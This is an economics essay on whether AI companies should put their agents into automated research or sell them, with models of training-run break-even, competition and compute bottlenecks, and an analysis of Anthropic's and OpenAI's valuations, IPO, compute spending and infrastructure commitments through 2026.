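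Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. The result depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to further research, and how close software already is to its physical limits. An acceleration of this size would be commercially important even if it were temporary.

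### Do more researchers need more chips?

Erdil and Barnett's main objection to the software loop is that researchers also need to run experiments. A company could create a million AI researchers and still have only enough chips to test a few of their ideas.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (*σ*) between labour and compute. When *σ* is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, so research can keep growing on a fixed number of chips. When *σ* is below 1, a fixed number of chips limits how far research can grow, however much labour is added. The table assumes that labour and compute start out equally important and that compute stays fixed.

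| Increase in research labour | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.7 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0× | 2.4× | 3.2× | 4.6× |
| 100-fold | 1.0× | 3.7× | 10× | 35× |
| Unlimited | 1.0× | 5.0× | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research, which Kwa used, has a *σ* of 1. Erdil and Barnett point to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they expect a software-only acceleration to end before efficiency improves 10-fold.

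Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* for AI research using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The companies used much more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages, as expected if they could easily replace labour with compute. The resulting estimate of *σ* was 2.58.

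Whitfill and Wu got a very different result when they counted experiments at close to the scale of the newest models instead of raw compute. Each chip-hour had become cheaper, but models had grown so much that the cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. With this measure, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

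The data aren't good enough to decide between the two. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs that year. The higher estimate of *σ* dropped to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, a value that would mean compute does set a ceiling.

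Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a company learns to train a model with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments with models of that quality on the same chips. But this doesn't help if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest training run. The company can use the same discovery to train a more capable model with all its chips, and an experiment at that scale then takes as much compute as before.

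Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. If a run a thousandth of the size predicted the results at full scale, the company could do a thousand times as many runs. The gain would be large but would happen only once, unless AI kept getting better at making such predictions. There is also evidence that small runs can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues in which pre-training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. One possible reason, they note, is that companies looked for methods that worked at large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, companies might look for different methods.

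People could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments aside and models research as a set of tasks, some of which only humans can do. Better AI does more work per chip and shrinks the share of human-only tasks. If that share starts at 20% and falls by 0.5% for each 1% improvement in the technology, doubling the technology would cut it to 14%. Because the tasks depend on one another, those that still need humans could slow the rest.

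Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of *σ* have very different implications for an AI company. If *σ* is near 2.58, using agents for research could pay well even without new chips. If it is near zero, the company has to buy chips in proportion to the agents it uses, and it needs revenue or investors to pay for those chips.

### Who gets the gains

The private return goes to the company that pays for the research, while the social return also includes everyone else's gains and losses. Erdil and Barnett argue that most of the value of research goes to others, which gives companies less reason to use AI for research. A rival can hire the researchers, read their papers, or infer from the new product what is possible.

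A discovery in AI can spread to rivals and help them make further discoveries. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that this sharing can make progress self-amplifying across the field even when it isn't within any single organisation. Suppose each improvement at one of three labs leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.25 at each of the other two. Progress within a single lab would die out because 0.6 is below 1, but across the field each improvement leads to 1.1 more, so progress amplifies itself. The lab that pays for the original improvement receives only part of the benefit.

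A short lead can be profitable. Suppose a company releases a better model three months before its rivals and earns an extra $2 billion of revenue. At Anthropic's gross margin of 85%, it keeps $1.7 billion before paying for research. But if $1.5 billion of the revenue came from customers who left a competitor, much of the company's gain is the competitor's loss. Once rivals catch up, prices fall and customers get most of the benefit. The private return can therefore be higher than the social return during the company's lead and lower afterwards.

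Some people expect a company's lead to last much longer if AI automates research. Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This would require the leader's research to speed up more than its rivals' research, which is less likely if discoveries spread quickly or if every company is waiting for chips. The price of a given level of performance falls steeply after AI first reaches it, which suggests that rivals currently catch up quickly.

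Selling agents for ordinary work also benefits people other than the seller. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that chatbot users gain substantially more than the companies earn. So leakage of benefits to others doesn't by itself make selling agents the better choice for an AI company, though a sale brings in money immediately. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that very rapid progress could leave less time for safeguards and concentrate power in one company or government. Those harms would reduce the social return, even if they didn't fall on the company that speeds up.

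### Slow organisations and uneven skills

Broad automation can also take a long time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may help find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to work on shortening such delays.

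Estimates of what broad automation is worth differ enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts two views. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over, and how soon.

An AI company can change how it works much faster than a hospital or a bank can, as OpenAI's researchers did when they took up agents. In the short run, this favours automating research over automating other work. But the company still has to sell the resulting models, and if customers are slow to reorganise, a better model may not sell much more than the old one did.

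The skills that help with AI research may also differ from those customers need. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as making code run faster, from "broad" ones that help in the wider economy. The narrow ones could improve rapidly through the research loop while the broad ones improve slowly, perhaps for lack of data. An AI company's benchmark scores would then rise much faster than its sales.

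Such a burst could also end. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient would cut total compute by 45%. Making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only 50%, since the other step would still need the same amount of compute.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers written by frontier agents. This is evidence that AI can't fully automate research today, but agents that can't write a good paper may still find cheaper ways to train a model.

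### Which assumptions decide the comparison

Erdil and Barnett mainly address where AI's economic value will come from, while Forethought mainly addresses how fast AI will improve. Both could be right, because a company earns most of the return on AI research by later selling better agents for other work. Suppose its yearly profit from agents would rise from $10 billion to $50 billion in steps of $10 billion, then stay there. If automated research brings that path forward by a year, the company gains $10 billion in each of the first four years, or $40 billion in total. If profit instead levelled off at $20 billion, the total gain would be only $10 billion.

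A large market for ordinary work therefore makes automated research more valuable, but only if the market's growth depends on better models. If customers need ten years to reorganise however good the model is, releasing the next one sooner gains the company little. And if rivals speed up just as much, competition could pass most of the $40 billion to customers.

How far research could bring the path forward depends mostly on *λ*/*β* and *σ*. If *λ*/*β* is well above 1 and researchers can learn enough from small experiments, a company could gain several years of progress without many more chips, and research could be a better use of agents than almost anything customers would pay for. If useful experiments have to be large, the benefit of adding agents runs out quickly, and a company with a fixed number of chips would do better to sell its agents' time to customers once its experiments have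 the compute they need.

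## Models of the decision to pay for a training run

Whether an AI company sells its agents' time or uses it for research, it regularly has to decide whether to pay for another model. The basic rule is to train the model if the profit it earns before a better one replaces it, discounted to the present, exceeds the cost of making it. If sales run at a steady rate, that means

*m* × *R* × *L* × *d* > *C*

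*R* is the model's sales per year, and *L* is the number of years before a better model replaces it. *m* is the gross margin after serving costs. *d* is a discount for waiting. At 10% a year, $1 received a year from now is worth about 91 cents today. *C* is everything the company would save by cancelling the model, so it includes experiments, data and staff but not money already spent. *C* can be much larger than the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

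A model that costs $10 billion and earns a 60% margin needs $16.7 billion of sales to break even, before discounting. If it sells for only six months, it needs sales at an annual rate of $33 billion. If the company pays the $10 billion an average of nine months before the sales come in, a 10% discount rate raises the required rate to about $36 billion.

In practice, a model's sales decline gradually. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this decline with weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share. The half-life was nine weeks in programming, the main use of agents, while share in translation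 did not decline.

A shrinking share of a fast-growing market can still bring in a lot of money. Zhang and colleagues expressed a model's discounted lifetime sales as a multiple of its annual sales rate shortly after launch. Their multiples give the following break-even sales rates for a $10 billion model.

| Market growth per year | Lifetime sales, in years at the launch rate | Launch rate needed, 30% margin | 60% margin | 85% margin |
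|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $83bn | $42bn | $29bn |
| 2.7-fold | 0.53 | $63bn | $31bn | $22bn |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | $51bn | $26bn | $18bn |
| 12.5-fold | 1.20 | $28bn | $14bn | $10bn |

The two middle rows are closest to OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent growth. The required rates may be too high for companies that sell mostly to large businesses, because these businesses switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

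### Each model as a separate business

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that AI companies can lose money every year even though each of their models is profitable. In the version The Decoder reports, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, while spending $1 billion on its successor. The first model makes a $100 million profit, but the company loses $800 million in 2024. Amodei also made this argument on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025.

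Suppose a company sells one model each year while training the next. Each model earns *k* times its training cost, after subtracting the cost of serving customers, and the next model costs *g* times as much to train. The company's profit for the year is then (*k* − *g*) times the training cost of the model it is selling. With *k* = 2 and *g* = 10, it loses eight times that cost. If training costs stopped growing (*g* = 1), it would make a profit equal to that cost.

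Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, points out that spending more on each new model works only if each one keeps returning about twice its cost, which requires customers to pay much more for the next one. The latest model is also always the largest investment. If the first two models cost $100 million and $1 billion and each earned twice its cost, the company has made a profit of $1.1 billion. A third model that costs $10 billion and earns $8 billion would lose $2 billion, more than the first two made.

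Amodei gave a second argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training, leaving a $50 billion profit before other costs. In general, sales cover the whole compute bill if the share of compute used for training and research is smaller than the gross margin. Here the training share is one half and the gross margin is two thirds.

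Anthropic met this condition in the first half of 2026, when its gross margin was about 85%. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), at least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which matches Anthropic's accounts. OpenAI did not meet the condition in 2025, when its gross margin was 33%. It spent about $8.3 billion on research compute and $8.8 billion on serving, so research took nearly half of the total.

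Those OpenAI figures come from *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI that tested Amodei's first argument on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish sales by model, so the study covers all its products from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025, to the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11. Sales came to about $6 billion and serving cost about $4 billion, which left about $2 billion. But OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5 came out. At that rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn the money back, but GPT-5.2 came out after four. Staff, marketing and administration for running the products would also have used up most of the $2 billion.

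The comparison between gross profit and development cost depends on which research counts towards GPT-5, since some of it probably helped later models. When Sevilla and colleagues included GPT-5.2, gross profit rose to about $4 billion by early 2026, but development cost rose to more than $7 billion. Nearly half the serving cost was for free users. Excluding that cost would raise GPT-5's own gross profit to almost $4 billion, still less than its $5 billion development cost.

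Anthropic passes a similar test in 2026. At an 85% margin, its second-quarter gross profit was about $9.8 billion, well above its total first-quarter operating expenses of $6.4 billion. The test was much easier to pass because sales had more than doubled between the two quarters. Amodei's account therefore fits Anthropic in the spring of 2026 better than it fits OpenAI in late 2025.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a company which stopped training would keep its profits for only a couple of months, so it has little choice but to pay for the next model. Amodei replied that training costs will level off, because compute is growing about threefold a year and the economy can't sustain that rate. He also expects only three or four companies to survive, as in cloud computing, which would keep margins above zero. Costs show no sign of levelling off yet. According to Epoch AI's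 *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year.

### What the simple rule leaves out

Patel's objection points to a gap in the rule, which should compare a new model's profit with what the company would earn if it didn't train one, not with zero. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its market share in a year. Suppose a company sells $40 billion a year in a market that isn't growing. Without a new model, its sales over the next year would total about $17 billion as its share fell. A new model that merely kept sales at $40 billion would save $23 billion of sales, worth about $14 billion at a 60% margin. That would justify spending $10 billion on training even though revenue didn't rise.

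This pressure may be increasing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that more models are clustering near the top of performance rankings and that usage is spreading across more developers.

The rule also leaves out the gain from using the model in research. If a $10 billion model makes $20 billion of later research compute 10% more effective, it saves the company about $2 billion, which lowers the sales needed to break even from $16.7 billion to $13.3 billion. Some of what the company learns in training also carries over to later models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by 40–50% a year, far more slowly than sales of a single model do.

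A training run can also be worth paying for because of what the company learns from it. Suppose a $10 billion run has a 30% chance of earning $25 billion after serving costs and a 70% chance of earning only $3 billion. On average it earns $9.6 billion, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth paying for. Now suppose the company could first do a $1 billion run that would earn $0.6 billion and show which case applies. It would lose $0.4 billion on the small run but have a 30% chance of making a $15 billion profit on the large one, for an average gain of $4.1 billion. These numbers are invented, and a real test would be less conclusive. Rivals can also learn from the result without paying for it, which is a reason to wait. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) links AI races to earlier economic work on this choice between waiting for information and moving first.

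Companies must also decide how much to spend on a run. In Amodei's account, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount and each extra dollar adds less. If each doubling of training spending adds *B* to gross profit, the company does best by spending *B*/ln 2, or about 1.44*B*. If *B* is $10 billion, it should spend $14.4 billion. If the market for agents doubles in size and *B* rises to $20 billion, the best amount also doubles. Expected revenue therefore directly determines the training budget, even if the technology doesn't change.

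### How competition raises spending

A training run that is profitable for one company may only take profits from another. Suppose two companies split a market that yields $40 billion a year after serving costs. Training a better model costs $8 billion, and if only one company has a better model, it gets three quarters of the market. The table shows the first company's profit.

| | Rival trains | Rival doesn't train |
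|---|---|---|
| Company trains | $12bn | $22bn |
| Company doesn't train | $10bn | $20bn |

Each company earns more by training, regardless of what the other does, so both train and make $12 billion each. Each would have made $20 billion if neither had trained. But if the better models enlarged the market to $60 billion, each would make $22 billion, more than if neither had trained. Whether a race wastes the companies' money depends on how much of the new revenue comes from rivals.

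Zhang and colleagues built a more realistic model, in which two developers decide each month whether to pay for a new release. They compared the developers' choices with those of a cartel maximising joint profit and a planner who also counts customers' gains.

| Releases per developer per year | Cartel | Rivals | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release costs 0.6% of annual market revenue | 3 | 4 | 6–12 |
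| Each release costs 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3–4 |

The rival developers spend more than is profitable for them as a group, but less than would be best for developers and customers combined. At costs between 1% and 3%, the developers never settle into a stable pattern, so the model gives no prediction in that range.

The previous model also ignores any danger from moving fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Gan took the 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs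 put half their compute into research. The results therefore illustrate how large the effect of racing could be rather than estimate it. Gan's model also leaves out customers' gains, so neither model weighs those gains against the shared risk.

Competition can also reduce spending. In *Power Couple?* (2026), two developers choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition lowers what each earns from extra capability, so a dominant developer has more reason to expand its compute than one facing strong competition. This effect matters most when rivals' models are close substitutes. Amodei, at least, feels pushed to spend more. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

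### GATE: investing ahead of revenue

Epoch AI's GATE model starts from what automating work would be worth to the whole world, rather than from what customers will pay a company, as the models above do. In GATE, investment buys chips and better software, and more compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. This automation raises output, some of which is reinvested. A single planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI and other investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, and the model includes no companies.

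Potlogea and Ho report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. That is roughly 35 times what the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) explains that the planner invests before AI produces much because it expects large gains later.

World labour earns about $50 trillion a year. If full automation would add that much to annual output and is 11 years away, bringing it forward by a year would add $50 trillion in year 10, worth about $31 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. A company that expected to keep 2% of the gain would value that one-year acceleration at about $600 billion today. Spending far ahead of revenue can therefore be rational, but the amount worth spending depends heavily on how much of the gain the investor keeps.

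Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic. Allowing for research benefits that go to others barely changed the model's investment for 2025. Adding an even chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks cut it to about 15% of world output. They couldn't fully explain why real investment was still much lower, but they took the gap as some evidence that the world was investing too little.

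The model's other predictions are a reason to doubt that conclusion. By default, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. In empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. They called the curve linking compute to automation arbitrary and objected to GATE's assumption that all pairs of tasks are equally easy to substitute for each other, including trimming hedges and driving a bus.

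In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of technology but criticised its fixed relationship between human and AI labour. Golub also noted that companies in a winner-take-all market may overinvest to secure a future monopoly, which a planner would never do. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, acknowledges that the model leaves out competition between companies. Ryan Greenblatt thinks GATE effectively ignores AI that is better or faster than people, and it doesn't include the compute that research experiments use.

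Epoch AI warns against treating the GATE model's numbers as precise predictions. The model's most useful result is the qualitative finding that current revenue needn't limit investment if investors expect AI to automate a large share of work. The model can't show how much one company should pay for a training run, because it doesn't include prices, rivals or profits.

### Break-even revenue

A rough break-even estimate for the industry can start from the cost of data centres. Epoch AI puts a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If its owner needs a 10% return and replaces everything after five years, customers have to pay about $10.9 billion a year. That is within the $10–15 billion range Amodei gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He also estimated how much capacity the industry would build, and combining that with the yearly cost per gigawatt gives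 the yearly revenue needed to pay for each year's construction.

| Year built | Capacity | Revenue needed if it lasts 5 years | If it lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | $110–160bn | $160–240bn |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | $330–440bn | $490–650bn |
| 2028 | 100 GW | $1.1tn | $1.6tn |
| 2029 | 300 GW | $3.3tn | $4.9tn |

These figures cover only compute. If staff and other costs take 20% of revenue, the industry needs 25% more revenue. The three-year column is pessimistic because buildings and power equipment outlast chips.

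Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest annualised revenues total about $130 billion, roughly what the 2026 construction requires. But the industry also has to pay for earlier construction, and companies such as Google use some of the capacity for their own products.

The later rows depend on very fast growth. In the slower of Amodei's scenarios, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028 and trillions by 2030. Amodei said Anthropic doesn't buy even more compute because "if you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves". A company that bought its share of the 2028 capacity expecting trillions that year could go bankrupt before the revenue arrived.

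PitchBook made a similar calculation for Anthropic in June 2026, working backwards from the company's $965 billion valuation. It assumed that shareholders require a 12% annual return and that free cash flow, the cash left after all costs including training, taxes and equipment, grows 3% a year after 2030. Anthropic would need $120–135 billion of free cash flow in 2030 to justify the valuation. At the top of that range, the company would be worth $135 billion ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) = $1.5 trillion in 2030, or about $950 billion in 2026 after discounting at 12% a year. PitchBook expected Anthropic to keep 30–35% of its revenue as free cash flow if its gross margin was 40–50%, so Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030.

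The same method shows how the required revenue changes with other assumptions, discounting over four years.

| Growth after 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 if 20% becomes free cash flow | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | $759bn | $506bn | $380bn |
| 3% a year | $683bn | $456bn | $342bn |
| 5% a year | $531bn | $354bn | $266bn |

PitchBook values Anthropic at $180–290 billion in its pessimistic case, which assumes a gross margin below 35% and 2030 revenue of $150–200 billion. It values the company at $1.15–1.65 trillion if the margin is above 55% and revenue is $400–500 billion.

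PitchBook's margin estimate subtracts all compute costs, including research, not only serving costs, so Anthropic's 85% gross margin doesn't put it in the optimistic case. On that basis, Anthropic's margin was about 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third, near the bottom of the range that the $965 billion valuation requires. Anthropic would also have to increase its revenue by 50–60% a year from its third-quarter pace to reach $345–450 billion in 2030.

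## Financing records: how revenue and expectations move money into training

PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion made sense only if its revenue reached several hundred billion dollars by 2030. In November 2026, investors paid a price that valued the company more than 50% higher. Records of funding rounds, share sales and supply contracts show how much money companies raised on such expectations, when it arrived and how much of it has gone into training.

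### What investors paid for each dollar of sales

| Anthropic | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ run-rate | Money raised | Share of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183bn | $5bn | 37 | $13bn | 7% |
| February 2026 | $380bn | $14bn | 27 | $30bn | 8% |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $47bn | 21 | $65bn | 7% |
| November 2026 | $1.5tn | $80bn | 19 | $118bn | 8% |

Sacra gives the valuations and amounts for the three private rounds. The last run-rate is Sacra's estimate for the end of October, and the others are Anthropic's own figures. For instance, Anthropic (2025) put its run-rate at over $5 billion when it announced the September round.

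Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November, but its run-rate revenue rose nearly sixfold, so investors were paying less for each dollar of current sales. At February's ratio of valuation to run-rate revenue, the company would have been worth about $2.2 trillion in November, so sales growth was more than enough to account for the whole increase. This ratio tends to fall as a company gets bigger, because investors expect slower growth.

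The valuation still depends mostly on expectations. If Anthropic had $80 billion in revenue every year forever and kept 30% of it as free cash flow, investors who wanted the 12% return in PitchBook's calculation would pay $24 billion ÷ 0.12 = $200 billion for the company. The other $1.3 trillion of the valuation depends on expected growth.

Anthropic sold 7–8% of itself in each round, but the amount it raised grew from $13 billion to $118 billion. Rising revenue thus let it raise more money without selling a larger share. In May and November it raised about $1.40 to $1.50 for every dollar of run-rate revenue.

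OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, which means it sold about 14% of the company. Its first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion, or $23 billion annualised, so investors paid about 37 times annualised revenue. Anthropic's investors paid a much lower multiple in both February and May, even though OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI's round therefore depended more on expected returns than Anthropic's did.

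OpenAI has since delivered part of the growth those investors were paying for. Its revenue run-rate tripled from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). In February 2025, SoftBank announced that its companies would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products, including agents, but OpenAI's 2025 accounts show only $867 million of revenue from SoftBank. The spending may have started late.

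### The share sale

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each, for $91.6 billion before fees. Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of stock at the same price.

Demand in the final days raised the value of Anthropic's IPO from about $61 billion, at the middle of the planned price range, to $81 billion. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70–78 each but ended up offering 980 million at $83, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The extra $20 billion is twice what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, though nothing about its sales had changed in the meantime. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Oreskovic reports that the proceeds will help pay for the computing infrastructure that trains Anthropic's models.

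Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, investors were paying about 22 times run-rate revenue.

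A rise in a poor market suggests that buyers wanted Anthropic in particular rather than technology shares in general. But only about 6% of the company's shares were on offer, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price. None of the first-day gain went to Anthropic, which would have raised $15 billion more if it had sold its new shares at $97. A higher share price helps a company pay for training only when it sells more shares, or pays staff and suppliers with them.

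### Most of the investors' money is still in the bank

*Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of the year. By the end of September the company had $131.9 billion, and Mowshowitz concluded that it had spent very little money.

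It had spent a great deal on compute, but by then customers were covering the cost.

| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41m | $433m | $10.56 |
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5bn | $4.4bn | $1.72 |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.2bn | $18.8bn | $0.57 |

In 2023, customers paid for less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute, so investors paid for nearly all of its training. In 2026, sales more than covered its compute spending, and operations generated cash. The 2023 compute figure comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and Parekh gives the revenue.

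From 2023 to 2025, investors therefore paid for the models that created the agent business. Customers have largely paid for the models Anthropic trained in 2026, while the money investors put in that year mostly supports promises to buy compute in later years. OpenAI is at an earlier stage, with investors still covering the gap between its revenue and its costs.

### Research and serving

A company could also spend its extra revenue on chips for answering customers' requests, without increasing training. Anthropic's accounts make it possible to check this for the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total compute bill, and Kahn gives the cost of serving customers. The 2025 figures follow from the growth rates that Kahn and Parekh report.

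| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2bn | $16.3bn | $15.1bn |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.3bn | $8.9bn | $6.6bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.0bn | $2.4bn | $1.4bn |
| Research and other uses | $1.3bn | $6.5bn | $5.2bn |

Nearly 80% of Anthropic's extra compute spending went to research and other uses, which include free users and the staff's own use of Claude. Spending on these uses grew fivefold, while the cost of serving customers slightly more than doubled. For each extra dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 34 cents more on research and other uses. The cost of serving customers may include a few costs besides compute, such as payment fees, in which case more of the compute spending went to research and other uses.

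This is fairly strong evidence that more money has gone into training as revenue has grown, at least at Anthropic. It would be stronger if the company published the research figure separately.

OpenAI spent almost equal amounts on research and serving in 2025. If free users accounted for nearly half of serving costs all year, as they did in late 2025, research and free users together made up almost three quarters of the combined spending, about the same share as research and other uses at Anthropic. Because OpenAI has many more free users, research made up less of that share than it did at Anthropic.

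In September, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its research compute. In one week of July, AI-driven research, part of Anthropic's plan to automate its research, took only about 12% of its research compute, and safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research took 73% of all compute that week, and the week was typical of the third quarter, those shares were worth roughly $66 million and $33 million. The AI-driven share has probably risen since, because the company's own use of Claude was growing very quickly.

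### $895 billion of promises

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has spent so far. Rijo reports that its amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

| Payments due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8bn | $70bn |
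| October 2027 to the end of 2030 | $378bn | $116bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $448bn | $30bn |

Sacra gives the amounts for the first year and for the whole period before 2031, and the rest come from subtraction. Payments after 2030 will probably be above their average in the early years, because many of the contracts will end well before 2045.

Earlier totals for Anthropic were lower. In September, Parekh's *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* put Anthropic's total at $517 billion. Forlini counted $542–567 billion in the October prospectus, and Kahn put the total at up to $750 billion including leases for chips. The totals differ partly because they include different things, but Anthropic was also still signing contracts. Its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its two filings, according to Rijo.

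The largest items also include up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX through 2029. Parekh's article on the prospectus lists about $161 billion of five-year leases on Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic has also begun to set up its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent under five-year leases.

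Anthropic could benefit from relying less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since those companies also compete with it for chips. In June, PitchBook (2026) warned that investors would demand a higher return unless the prospectus set out a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. But a lease is a fixed cost too, so spreading the commitments among more suppliers doesn't make them easier to pay.

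Customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Many of their contracts let them reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. Even if all $13.8 billion of contracted revenue arrived in time, it would cover about a fifth of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic must pay in the first year. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If Anthropic keeps its third-quarter ratio of $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, it would need about $200 billion in annual revenue to support payments of $116 billion a year.

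The share sale gives Anthropic time to reach that point. It brought the company's cash to about $250 billion. The next table assumes that revenue stays constant from October 2026, that Anthropic makes only the payments it has already promised, and that staff and other cash costs stay at about $18 billion a year.

| Annual revenue from October 2026 | What happens to the cash |
|---|---|
| $120bn | About $235bn left at the end of 2030 |
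| $80bn | About $65bn left at the end of 2030 |
| $60bn | Runs out in autumn 2030 |
| $40bn | Runs out in late 2029 |

So Anthropic could survive several years without growth, but it would still owe $448 billion after that. It could also sublet capacity it didn't need, as SpaceX does, but a fall in demand for agents would probably affect its rivals too and push rents down. Amodei's warning that being off by a year could destroy a company applied to a company that buys compute with money it hasn't earned yet. With $250 billion in hand, Anthropic can survive being wrong by more than a year, and that margin for error is a large part of what investors paid for in 2026.

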